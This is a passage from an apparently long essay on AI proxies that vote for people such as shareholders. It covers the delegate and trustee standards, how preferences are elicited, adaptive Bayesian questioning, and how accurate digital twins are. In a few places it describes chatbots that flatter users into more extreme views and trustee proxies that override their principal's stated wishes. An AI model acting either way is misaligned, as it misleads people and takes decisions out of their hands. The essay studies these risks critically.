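But experts rarely agree on what is good for a particular person. Economists support free trade mostly for its overall benefits, and a steelworker may still lose his job to imports. A parent may accept that vaccines are safe but still object to schools requiring them. Closer agreement with experts can suggest that fewer votes rest on factual mistakes, but it can't show that the votes served the voters' interests.

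It also can't show why the trustee votes changed. On these five topics the models' defaults almost always matched the expert view, so a model using its knowledge would vote much the same way as one voting for its own opinions. To tell them apart, a tester would need topics on which the default is wrong.

The results on contested topics are ambiguous for a different reason. The default question was about what would benefit society, while the trustee prompts were about what would benefit the person. Someone on a low income may gain from a public pension, so a trustee vote for one doesn't necessarily show bias. Claude Sonnet opposed a higher minimum wage by default, but it voted for one 72% of the time as a trustee and 64% as a delegate, so in this case at least it wasn't just substituting its default.

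The scores can miss a voter's principles. Margaret, another imaginary voter, is a staunch Republican in poor health who believes in self-reliance. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a government pension for everyone over 65. As her trustee, it scored the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, compared with 50 and 40 without it, so its vote is yes however the two terms are weighted. Weighing the present against the future can't resolve her conflict, which is between her principles and her finances. GPT-4o's explanation of the scores mentions her health costs and her grandchildren but not her belief in self-reliance.

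Margaret is simulated, so nobody can ask her which vote she would endorse. Her delegate vote is only a model's prediction of how a Republican would vote, so the 19% figure partly reflects how models portray Republicans. Fulay and colleagues recommend repeating the work with real people and asking them whether they accept trustee reasoning once they understand the trade-off.

### Which mistakes can the principal catch?

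The delegate standard leaves the decision with the principal. It also makes errors easy to define, because any vote that differs from her own ballot counts as an error.

A proxy that faithfully follows a shareholder's stated wishes will repeat her mistakes at every company whose shares she owns. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly criticizes assistants that serve only expressed wishes, because they reinforce impulses that users would later reject.

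A delegate may also flatter its principal. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, cite experiments in which chatbots made people more extreme and more certain by validating their views. People also saw those chatbots as unbiased. Burke ended his speech by telling the voters that they did not want a flatterer. But a delegate can obey its principal without flattering her, by voting as instructed while telling her that her facts are wrong.

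A trustee could act on the better information directly, but its judgment comes from a model that may serve thousands of other people. Burke's colleagues in Parliament had different opinions and could outvote him. If one model voted for many people, its errors would tend to push all their votes in the same direction. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread trusteeship could concentrate power in the companies that provide the models.

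An unfaithful vote is also much harder to identify under the trustee standard. When a trustee votes yes and the worker would have voted no, it may have misjudged her interests or served them better than her own vote would have. To find out which, she needs a separate account of her interests, and it isn't clear who should write it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define a good life.

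A proxy can settle some of these cases by matching the principal's values instead of her answers. If losing the customers would eliminate more jobs than the targets would, the worker's concern for jobs is a reason to vote yes. But Margaret may know that she would gain from the pension and oppose it anyway, in which case her proxy should vote no. Facts and values can't always be separated this clearly, because a proxy has to choose which facts to bring up, and some people form their preferences only when asked.

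### Warning, choosing by topic and abstaining

A proxy could also warn its principal and then obey her. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that AI agents should be fiduciaries, with a duty to serve their clients' best interests, as lawyers have. It concludes that an agent asked for tips on the best vape should act as an adviser who respects the user's autonomy, not as a moral authority. On the same principle, the worker's proxy would tell her about the customers' plans before the vote, and vote no if she still wanted it to.

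This works only if she reads the warning in time. If the proxy sends one for each of several hundred proposals, she will probably stop reading them, so it should warn her only about facts that seem likely to change her mind. The rule also gives the proxy nothing to obey when none of her instructions cover the proposal.

She could instead choose a standard for each topic, perhaps having the proxy act as a trustee on auditor appointments and as a delegate on climate proposals. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) offers some support for this. In a survey of 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios, people's willingness to hand a task to AI varied substantially across areas of life. Many wanted AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final decision. However, someone who says in a survey that they want final approval may not bother to give it on the fortieth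 proposal.

The third possibility is to abstain. Habermolt's agents check the open debates at intervals the user sets, and join only those where they judge they know enough about the user. This judgment can be wrong. Low and colleagues found that opinions written this way resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic, which suggests that some agents joined when they knew too little. Abstaining can also be unfair, because people with unusual views lose influence if their proxies abstain more often.

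For most personal proxies, the sensible default seems to be a delegate that warns about factual mistakes and abstains when it has little information. A principal who wants a trustee can still choose one, but she should do so explicitly, because a trustee's mistakes are harder for her to detect.

### Does delegating a vote end deliberation?

Enríquez and colleagues object to delegating the vote at all, because people get the benefits of deliberation only by taking part. Deliberation changes their preferences, increases their empathy and makes them justify their views to one another. People who let AI form their opinions may end up with less coherent preferences and become less able to reason. If a principal stopped forming opinions, her proxy would also have less to learn from.

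In experiments on liquid democracy, a system in which people can pass their votes to others they trust, delegation did worse than having everyone vote and worse than letting people abstain. Participants also struggled to judge how good a potential delegate was. Principals would have the same difficulty judging AI proxies, though these proxies need not concentrate votes in a few hands, as liquid democracy can.

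The usual reply is that most people already skip many of these decisions. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes an AI delegate for every citizen partly because nobody could form an opinion on every piece of legislation. Fulay and colleagues make the same point about small investors, most of whom don't vote. An investor who would have thrown the ballot away loses no deliberation when a proxy fills it in. Fulay and colleagues also hope a proxy could make investors more engaged by explaining unexpected votes and pointing out the few proposals that involve their core values.

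This reply is convincing for routine shareholder proposals but weaker for a local ballot measure that neighbours argue about for weeks. A proxy could replace that discussion, and could also remove a non-voter's last reason to start paying attention.

A proxy that interviews its principal might preserve some of the effects of deliberation. Enríquez and colleagues describe a study in which a language model asked people to argue for their own positions and gave them no new information. Their positions became less extreme, apparently because they got better at seeing other perspectives. The worker's proxy could question her in the same way about jobs and emissions, although she still wouldn't hear from the engineer who knows about the fuel at her home port.

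## How does a proxy learn what its principal values?

A proxy has to learn about the shipping worker before it can follow either her wishes or her interests. Researchers call finding out what a person prefers *elicitation*. A designer can give her a questionnaire, interview her, collect her past choices and writings, ask her to write rules, or fine-tune a model. These methods reveal different things about her, and most of them are poor at showing how much she cares.

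### Questionnaires, interviews, past behaviour and rules

A questionnaire puts the same questions to everyone, so a proxy can compare a few of the worker's answers with other people's and guess the rest. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts people's answers to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and science. Compared with predictions that ignored the individual, about eight answers gave 93.5% of the improvement that all 131 would have given. But the researchers turned nearly every question into a choice between two statements by splitting its scale at the midpoint, so someone who finds religion very important looks the same as someone who finds it fairly important.

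An open interview can bring out reasons and exceptions that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire, but people tend to describe themselves in general terms. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), an AI interviewer questioned 46 adults for about an hour each, who then decided 25 dilemmas. GPT-5 predicted their answers with 40.0% accuracy using the full transcript and 39.2% without any information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was 40.7% accurate.

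Su and colleagues then used another model to look for the cause of the wrong predictions. In 85% of those it examined, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. The interviews did contain information about personality. GPT-5 named a participant's Myers-Briggs type within two guesses 33% of the time when given only the main questions, and 54% when given the follow-up questions too. But knowing that the worker is cautious and loyal isn't enough to tell how she would vote on emissions targets. The study is small and could have missed a gain of up to about three percentage points. The long interviews that made Fulay and colleagues hopeful had helped to predict survey answers, so interviews may predict attitudes better than decisions.

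Past choices show what the worker did and take none of her time, but they rarely show why she did it. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who likes articles about tennis, who may want to follow the professional game or improve their own serve. A vote for an emissions report is ambiguous in the same way. Many small investors also have hardly any past votes to learn from. A person's writings explain more, but only on the subjects they chose to write about.

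The worker can read and check a rule she wrote, and a rule can state priorities and exceptions directly. But people are not very good at foreseeing the cases their rules will have to cover. One participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address "should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in .edu. Similarly, the worker might write "oppose anything that cuts jobs" without foreseeing a proposal to close one dangerous shipyard.

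One person's votes are probably too few for fine-tuning, so researchers usually train a model on many people's answers. The model learns which views tend to go together and then needs only a few answers from somebody new. But it stores her views as numbers, which she can't correct the way she could correct written text. Xu and colleagues' system, for example, turns a person's answers into 32 numbers, which it uses to adjust a language model's internal activity. It predicted World Values Survey answers 2.6 percentage points better than a model given the same answers in its prompt, but the two were about equal on the questions that divided people. For a voting proxy, that gain seems too small to justify giving up a preference record that its principal can read.

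### How much does she care?

Suppose the worker's record shows that she supports both cutting emissions and protecting jobs. Her proxy can't decide from that record how to vote on a proposal that would cut a company's emissions by a fifth but eliminate fifty jobs.

Asking a principal to rate two competing aims out of five may not help, because she may give each a five. It is more useful to ask how much of one she would give up for the other, such as how many lost jobs she would accept. Her past choices can also show what she would trade, but only if they involved a sacrifice. If she moved her savings to a more expensive fund because it excludes oil companies, she is willing to pay something for her views.

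She may also care much more about one proposal than another, which a record of yes and no answers can't show, however long it is. A designer could ask her to divide 100 points among ten upcoming proposals according to how much she would mind a wrong vote on each.

Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios that force a trade-off, and questions about what people have done rather than what they admire. Their own study ended with four similar fixed questions, including one about a forced compromise, but these did not improve predictions. They concluded that the scenarios need to be closer to the decisions the model will have to predict. A shareholder's proxy would therefore need to ask about shareholder proposals.

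### Choosing the next question

The worker will answer only a limited number of questions, so a proxy should choose them carefully. A proxy using an adaptive method keeps several hypotheses about what she values, asks the question whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, updates the probability of each hypothesis, and repeats.

Suppose she once voted to make an oil company publish its emissions. She may have voted yes for transparency or for the environment, and to begin with the proxy gives each explanation a probability of 0.5. It considers asking whether she would also make the company publish its political donations. Suppose that 90% of people who vote for transparency would say yes, compared with 30% of people who vote for the environment. If she says yes, Bayes' rule gives:

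P(transparency | yes) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

If she says no, the same calculation with 0.1 and 0.7 gives 0.125. Either answer moves the proxy away from an even guess.

To compare questions, the proxy needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is *entropy*. If q is the probability of one of two hypotheses, then:

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Entropy is 1 bit when the hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when one of them has probability 1. Here it would fall from 1 bit to 0.81 after a yes or to 0.54 after a no. The proxy's predicted probability of a yes is 0.6, so the average entropy after the answer is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.54 ≈ 0.70 bits. The *expected information gain* is the average reduction in entropy, 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 bits.

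| Question | Chance of yes if she votes for transparency | Chance of yes if she votes for the environment | Probability of transparency after yes / after no | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the company publish its political donations? | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 / 0.125 | 0.30 bits |
| Should another oil company publish its emissions? | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 |
| Should annual meetings start an hour later? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 |

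Asking about a second oil company sounds relevant but is useless, because both hypotheses predict the same answer. Asking about meeting times is also useless, even though the proxy can't predict her answer. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with the example of asking about ice cream to learn a person's taste in films. The answer is hard to predict but has nothing to do with films.

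Many earlier systems nevertheless chose the question with the least predictable answer. Choudhury and colleagues compared the two approaches by giving GPT-4o twenty yes-or-no questions to identify a celebrity. It succeeded 86% of the time when it chose questions by expected information gain, 64% when it chose them by unpredictability, and 45% when it made up questions as it went along.

Suppose the worker says yes to publishing donations, and the proxy then asks whether she would support an emissions cut that the company never has to report. If 30% of transparency voters and 90% of environmental voters would support it, and she says no, the probability that she is a transparency voter rises from 0.75 to (0.75 × 0.7) / (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1) ≈ 0.95.

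But perhaps she voted for the original report because her union recommended it. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses the proxy already has, and this wasn't one of them, so the proxy can be 95% sure that her reason was transparency and still be wrong. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models tend to put too much confidence in a few hypotheses, and often propose ones that contradict the person's earlier answers. Their method therefore prompts the model for a varied set of hypotheses and discards any that don't fit what the person has said.

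### Does adaptive questioning work?

Li and colleagues tested a simple version in 2023 with 388 participants. Some answered GPT-4's questions for up to five minutes, while others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled examples. The researchers told GPT-4 to ask informative questions, but it did not calculate information gain. GPT-4 then predicted the participants' judgments on new cases. Even with this simple method, yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs did on all three topics: which articles people would read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The bread question is the closest to a vote, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance on that topic.

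Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, tested the full method on political opinions. They fine-tuned a model on many survey respondents' answers, then replayed the surveys of people it had not seen. The model picked questions from a set of twenty and used the answers to predict five others. Choosing questions by expected information gain led to better predictions than choosing at random, and it helped most with opinions that fewer than 30% of people held. This matters because a proxy that just guessed the majority position would already serve people with common views fairly well.

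In Xu and colleagues' test on the World Values Survey, one well-chosen question provided 43.5% of the improvement available from the full questionnaire, and two provided 70.1%. A standard adaptive test, the kind examiners use to measure ability, never got much above 40%. That test places everyone on one scale, which may be better suited to measuring arithmetic ability than values. The two methods performed about equally on a second survey, which covered medicine, science and people's general beliefs about the world.

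Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing how other people's preferences fit together. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) built a small statistical model of which preferences tend to occur together, such as wanting detailed explanations and wanting worked examples. After at most five questions, an assistant using it matched 80.8% of users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a much larger model that had learned to ask questions by trial and error. Most of the gain came from knowing which preferences go together, while adapting the questions to each user saved only about one question per conversation. The users were simulated, and the preferences concerned how an assistant should explain things, which is very different from voting.

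Bose and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which leading models asked users questions without such a method. In 29% of attempts, the final answer suited the user less well than a generic one would have. Badly chosen questions can therefore make a proxy's answers worse, as well as waste the principal's time.

These successes seem to conflict with the interview study, where adaptive follow-ups did no better than fixed ones (40.2% against 39.4%). The most likely explanation is that the studies asked about different things. Wang and colleagues predicted survey answers from other survey answers, as did Xu and colleagues, whereas Su and colleagues' interviewer asked about people's lives and characters, and the model then had to predict decisions. If so, a proxy's designer should focus more on including realistic proposals in the interview than on making it adaptive.

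### Ten votes in a Stanford classroom

*Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes a Stanford class in which about thirty undergraduates voted on ten real shareholder proposals without being told why. These were *held-out votes*, which people cast independently so that researchers can later test a proxy against them. The following week, each student trained an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 with the student's preference record in its prompt.

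The instructors had expected yes or no answers, but the students invented their own methods. One answered about twenty questions, noticed they kept returning to subjects she had already covered, and demanded ten quick ones she would find hard. Another told Claude to argue with him about his values. A third gave only five answers, but each was a long set of rules, with exceptions and sources of evidence. A fourth asked Claude what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on questions he hadn't answered. The fifth had Claude write a "constitution" for her from the newsletters she reads.

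The agents matched their students on 62% of votes on average. Two agents matched all ten votes, the one that had asked the hard questions and the one that had argued. Hall and colleagues conclude that these two methods are probably a good path forward, though they say knowing will take repeated tests. They note that if the agents had voted by coin flip, two would get perfect scores in only about one in 4,600 classes. That figure is correct for a class of 22 students, but for a class of thirty it would be about one in 2,450.

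Coin-flipping is the wrong comparison in any case, because the average agent was already better than a coin. Suppose every agent had a 62% chance of getting each vote right, whatever its student did. Each would get a perfect score with probability 0.62¹⁰ ≈ 0.0084, and the chance of two or more perfect scores among thirty is:

1 − 0.9916³⁰ − 30 × 0.0084 × 0.9916²⁹ ≈ 0.026

A chance of 2.6% is still low, but it is based on the assumption that all the students are equally predictable. Suppose half of them have consistent views that any agent would get right 74% of the time, and the agents of the other half are right only 50% of the time. The average is still 62%, but about 17% of classes would now have two or more perfect scores. The two successful students may have been easy to predict.

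The two students also used very different methods. One succeeded after about thirty questions and the other after a handful. To find out whether either method works, the class would have to assign methods at random, with several students using each. It would also need to compare the agents' predictions with simply guessing that every student votes with the majority. If the typical proposal split the students 62 to 38, that guess would have done as well as the agents did.

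Ten yes-or-no votes also can't show whether an agent has learned what its student would trade away. When the class put the agents in a simulated legislature, most turned out not to have learned this.

### When should a proxy ask?

However well the interview goes, some proposals will leave a proxy unsure. Buterin's proposed voting agent would consult its principal when it doesn't know how she would vote and the question is important. A simple rule combines the two conditions. Let p be the probability that the proxy is right, L the loss from a wrong vote and c the cost of interrupting her. The proxy should ask when:

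(1 − p)L > c

Suppose the worker would give up 50 minutes to avoid a wrong vote on a proposal, and an interruption takes two minutes. If the proxy has a 90% chance of being right, the expected loss from voting without asking her is 0.10 × 50 = 5 minutes, which is more than two, so it should ask. Now suppose the proxy is still right 90% of the time but estimates its chance at 98%. It calculates a loss of 0.02 × 50 = 1 minute and votes without asking. Over a hundred such proposals, it would cast about ten wrong votes instead of the two it expected. She would lose the equivalent of 500 minutes from the wrong votes, whereas asking every time would have taken 200.

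With these numbers, the proxy should ask whenever p is below 96%, so a fairly small error in its confidence is enough to make the rule fail. Language models easily make errors this large. Xu and colleagues found their model's raw probabilities so unreliable that they corrected them using other people's answers before making comparisons. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned model did better, with stated confidence that stayed close to its actual accuracy.

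A principal can't check her proxy's confidence with a handful of votes. A proxy that is right 98% of the time would match all ten held-out votes in 82% of tests, but one that is right 90% of the time would still do so in 35%. So even the two perfect scores at Stanford could come from an agent that would ask its principal far too rarely. A company that runs many proxies could check their confidence by pooling their held-out votes, but proxies that are accurate on average might still be overconfident about people with unusual views.

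The rule also assumes that the worker's answer is correct, but an answer she gives in two minutes may differ from her considered vote. If the two match 93% of the time, asking saves her only (0.93 − 0.90) × 50 = 1.5 minutes, which is less time than the interruption takes. The proxy would do better to ask only about proposals whose issues she has already thought about.

Finally, L has to come from her. A proposal about crew rest periods may look minor to everyone else but matter more to her than the choice of a chief executive.

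### What if principals hold back?

A principal may decide not to tell her proxy everything, because explaining takes effort and she may want to keep some things private. In *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Chen, Huang and Luo (2025) use game theory to work out how much people would reveal when each person's disclosure affects a shared decision.

Their model has two people, Alice and Bob, and a decision on a single scale, such as the size of an emissions cut. Each has a proxy that states a position, and the group adopts the average. A proxy that has learned nothing states the model default, μ. If its principal's true preference is θ and she chooses a level of disclosure α between 0 and 1, the position it states is, on average:

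λ(α)θ + (1 − λ(α))μ

The weight λ(α) rises from 0 to 1 as she reveals more. Each person tries to minimise the squared distance between the decision and their own preference, plus a cost of disclosure c(α):

(θ − decision)² + c(α)

Chen and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which neither person could do better by changing only their own disclosure. In equilibrium, nobody reveals everything, because the model puts an infinite penalty on complete disclosure. More interestingly, people who disagree reveal more than people who agree.

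For example, suppose Alice and Bob both want a decision 3 units above the default. Each relies partly on the other to move the average, so with the functions from the paper's simulations, λ(α) = α and c(α) = −ln(1 − α), each reveals only two-thirds of their preferences. The decision ends up 2 units above the default, lower than both want.

Now suppose that Bob wants a decision 3 units below the default. What he tells his proxy moves the average away from what Alice wants, so she reveals more to move it back, and he does the same. Each ends up revealing eight-ninths, at twice the cost. The decision is the default, as it would have been if neither had revealed anything. But neither can safely stop, because the decision would then move toward what the other wants.

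Imperfect proxies can still be worthwhile. When Alice and Bob agree, taking part directly would get them exactly the decision they want, but they are better off with proxies if the burden of taking part exceeds about 2.1 units for each of them on the same scale.

The model doesn't account for lying, which is a serious omission when the group averages positions. If Bob's proxy states the default, Alice can get the 3 units she wants by telling her proxy she wants 6. A yes-or-no vote removes this temptation because nobody can do more than vote yes.

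It doesn't remove the temptation to leave the explaining to others, which grows with the size of the group. Chen and colleagues analyse only two people, but their formulas extend easily to more. In a larger group, each person's disclosure moves the average less but is just as burdensome. With the same numbers, if 18 or more people all want a decision 3 units above the default, none of them has any reason to tell their proxy anything, so the group gets the default.

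## How often do AI proxies match the people they represent?

Suppose the shipping worker votes on 100 shareholder proposals before she sees how her proxy would have voted, and the two agree on 80 of them. If someone who had never met her could have predicted 78 of her 100 votes, the proxy has learned very little about her, even though an 80% agreement rate sounds fairly good.

### Is 80% a good score?

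The simplest comparison is with a proxy that always chooses whatever most shareholders choose. A prediction from demographic facts, such as her age, income and party, is usually harder to beat. A tester can also ask her to vote again a few weeks later and count how often she repeats her own answers. This is her *test-retest rate*. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Way of predicting her 100 votes | Correct |
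|---|---|
| Always choose what most shareholders choose | 74 |
| Predict from her age, income and party | 78 |
| Her proxy | 80 |
| Her own votes a few weeks later | 90 |

Here, using the interview and her full preference record gave her two more correct votes than using only facts that a marketing company could buy. Real systems can do worse. The models in Su and colleagues' interview study did not beat the majority guess, and the Stanford students' agents, at 62%, may not have either.

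The total also doesn't show which votes the proxy got right. She sided with the majority on 74 proposals and against it on 26. Her proxy might have matched her on 72 of the 74 but only 8 of the 26. She most needs her own proxy for those 26, because always voting with the majority would have matched her on the other 74. A tester should report the results for those 26 votes separately.

### How 72% becomes 88%

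Developers often divide a proxy's accuracy by the test-retest rate because they think software shouldn't be expected to predict a person's answers better than her own earlier answers do. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) did this with digital twins of 2,058 Americans. Each participant spent almost two and a half hours answering questions about personality, reasoning, money and politics. The researchers held back the answers to 16 classic experiments on judgment and bias, and to a set of decisions about whether to buy 40 products at given prices. GPT-4.1 mini received the other answers in its prompt and predicted the missing ones. A few weeks later, the participants did these 17 tasks again.

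On yes-or-no questions, a prediction scored 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. On questions with a scale, it earned credit for coming close:

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / range of the scale

On a 1-to-7 scale, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. An agreement rate would count that answer as wrong, so it would be lower than this average.

The twins' average accuracy was 71.72%, and the participants' own second answers scored 81.72%. Dividing one by the other gives about 88%. But answers chosen at random scored 59.17%, and the same division turns that into 72%. A scale on which random answers earn 72% makes everything look good. It is more informative to ask how far the twins got from random answers toward the participants' own consistency:

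(71.72 − 59.17) / (81.72 − 59.17) ≈ 0.56

| | Raw accuracy | Divided by test-retest | Share of the distance from random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 59.2% | 72% | 0% |
| Digital twins | 71.7% | 88% | 56% |
| Participants' second answers | 81.7% | 100% | 100% |

The test-retest rate isn't a true ceiling either, because a proxy can match a person more often than she repeats herself. The unsettled voter described earlier votes yes three times out of four, so she repeats her own vote 62.5% of the time. A proxy that always votes yes would match her 75% of the time and score 75 / 62.5 = 120%. Dividing by the test-retest rate raises a proxy's score more when people's views are less settled.

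### How much does personal information add?

Random answers are also too easy a comparison, because a model can predict many answers without knowing who is answering. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used a harder one. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes that ranged from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. They then varied how much the model, GPT-4.1, knew about each person:

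| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Proxies given a person's answers to hours of questions were 1.4 percentage points more accurate than proxies given no information about the person. The difference between them and proxies given 14 demographic facts was small enough to be due to chance.

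The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that gave higher answers than other twins. A correlation of 1 would mean the twins' answers rose exactly in line with the people's, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The correlation of 0.2 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

Personal information improved correlation more than accuracy. For example, suppose two shareholders with similar backgrounds rate a proposal 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographic facts might both rate it 3, while twins given full records might rate it 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the full-record twins put the shareholders in the right order. That would be useful to a researcher who wants to know which people like a proposal more, but it may not help a proxy. If people vote for anything they rate 5 or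 higher, the second shareholder's full-record twin would vote for the proposal when the shareholder wouldn't, while the demographic twin would vote correctly.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers. The answers varied less than those of the real participants on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also stereotyped, in that twins with full records answered more like twins with only demographic facts than like the people themselves. The twins represented some groups better than others. They had ideological leanings, including expressing more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms. Their answers were also too rational and too well informed. In Toubia and colleagues' earlier test, nearly 99% of the twins gave the correct number of African countries in the United Nations.

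The first two distortions would pull a proxy's votes toward the model's default and toward the usual views of people like its principal. The last could make it vote as though the principal had studied every proposal, which is a fault only if the proxy is supposed to match the vote she would cast today.

Better models have not solved this so far. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation from any version was 0.232. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) repeated Toubia and colleagues' tasks with six other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash. Accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, about the same as in the original study. These were not the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

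Zhang and Ma found much higher correlations when they compared each person's answers across several questions, instead of comparing people on one question. But a model can score well on that measure just by predicting which questions get high answers from nearly everyone. A proxy that relied on shareholders' usual tendency to approve auditors and reject most climate proposals would vote in a similar pattern for every investor in the fund.

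### When personal information helps more

Some twins improve much more when given personal data. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. Three open-weight models received up to 766 answers from each person and predicted 183 others. The best accuracy was 78.8%. The best correlation was 0.590, three times the average correlation Peng and colleagues found. One model, Qwen 3, was 10.8 percentage points more accurate with the full record than with an empty one.

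The likely reason is that most of the held-out questions concerned migration, housing, work, income and other circumstances, and only 3.8% concerned attitudes, values or personality. A model can predict a good deal about someone's income from the fact that she works part-time and rents a small flat. Her views on executive pay are harder to predict from other facts about her.

AI agents can still predict attitudes to some extent. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews. On a large American attitude survey, those agents' accuracy, divided by the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers when retested, was 0.83, compared with 0.74 for agents given only demographics. Peng and colleagues object that the interview data aren't public, so outsiders can't check how closely the interviews overlapped with the survey. Such overlap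 would be a flaw in a scientific test, but it is partly the goal when designing a proxy, since the worker's record should contain answers as close as possible to the votes the proxy will cast.

Kinzinger and Hartmann also tried giving the models the questions on which people's answers varied most. This worked no better than adding questions at random, perhaps because unpredictable answers aren't always informative.

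### Low average error without individual prediction

An average can look good even when a model treats everybody alike. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues published a clear example, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, in November 2026. They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person.

For openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 with the posts and 0.58 without them, so the posts seem to have helped. Scores drawn at random from the general population had an average error of 0.68. But Gemma, a much smaller model, had an average error of 0.47 without any posts, lower than GPT-4's error with them.

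GPT-4's estimates of openness were off by about 0.2 for the most open quarter of participants and by 1.1 for the least open quarter. The typical participant scored 4.25, so a model can get a low average error by rating nearly everyone as open, even if it is badly wrong about the unusual people who are not.

These models are old, three of them are small, and Facebook posts are a poor substitute for an interview. But the statistical problem would be the same with any model. If most investors in a fund support environmental proposals, a proxy service could report a high average agreement rate while regularly voting against the wishes of the few who oppose them.

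### Tests on votes

Few of these questions resemble those on a ballot. Fulay and colleagues, who propose AI proxies for shareholders, recommend collecting investors' real votes on existing proposals and checking whether a model can predict them, but they report no such test. Most of the direct evidence comes from politics.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used data from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Visitors saw two policies at a time from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the main candidates, and chose the one they preferred. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the 267 participants. They then gave the models basic facts about the other half, such as age, education and political leaning. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 77% of the second half's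 choices, and the next best predicted 70%.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, compares the models with a "bundle rule" based on party loyalty. The rule assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat it in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both policies came from the same candidate, where the rule cannot predict a choice.

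This was good evidence in 2024 that a model could capture more than party affiliation. But the models had no information about the held-out participants' views on particular policies, so 77% is a demographic baseline. A proxy that has interviewed its principal should do better. Some of the 77% may also come from policies that almost everyone liked, where guessing the majority view would have worked too.

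*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) compared AI ballots with human ones in American presidential elections and in a vote on how to spend a public budget in the Swiss city of Aarau. In the American elections, the two ballots ranked a pair of options the same way 84.5% of the time. In Aarau, they did so 28% of the time on practice ballots in a survey and less than 6% of the time on the real ballots, where voters spread points over many projects.

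The models had information about people's politics, which alone predicts most presidential votes, so the first figure is less impressive than it looks. The Aarau figures suggest that accuracy on yes-or-no proposals may not carry over to budgets. A conventional machine-learning model matched individuals slightly better than the language models did, so designers should include one among their baselines.

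### How well do relatives do?

AI proxies can be compared with relatives who make medical decisions for patients. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the predictions were right 68% of the time. Surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or when they had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand.

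The digital twins' 72% can't be compared directly with family members' accuracy, because the twins earned partial credit for near misses and answered different questions. A fair test would give a relative and a proxy the same ballots and compare both with guessing the majority's choice. The review shows that years of closeness don't guarantee accurate predictions, and that people let surrogates decide for them even though the surrogates are wrong about a third of the time. People may accept the errors because they want a particular person to decide, a reason that hardly applies to software.

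Bioethicists have also proposed ways to predict what incapacitated patients want. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested a "patient preference predictor", a demographic baseline that would base its estimate on the preferences of similar patients. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, close to an AI proxy, that would fine-tune a language model on the patient's own writings and other personal data. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that the personalised version may add less than its designers hope, so a hospital should test it against the simpler one before using it.

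### Whose proxies are less accurate?

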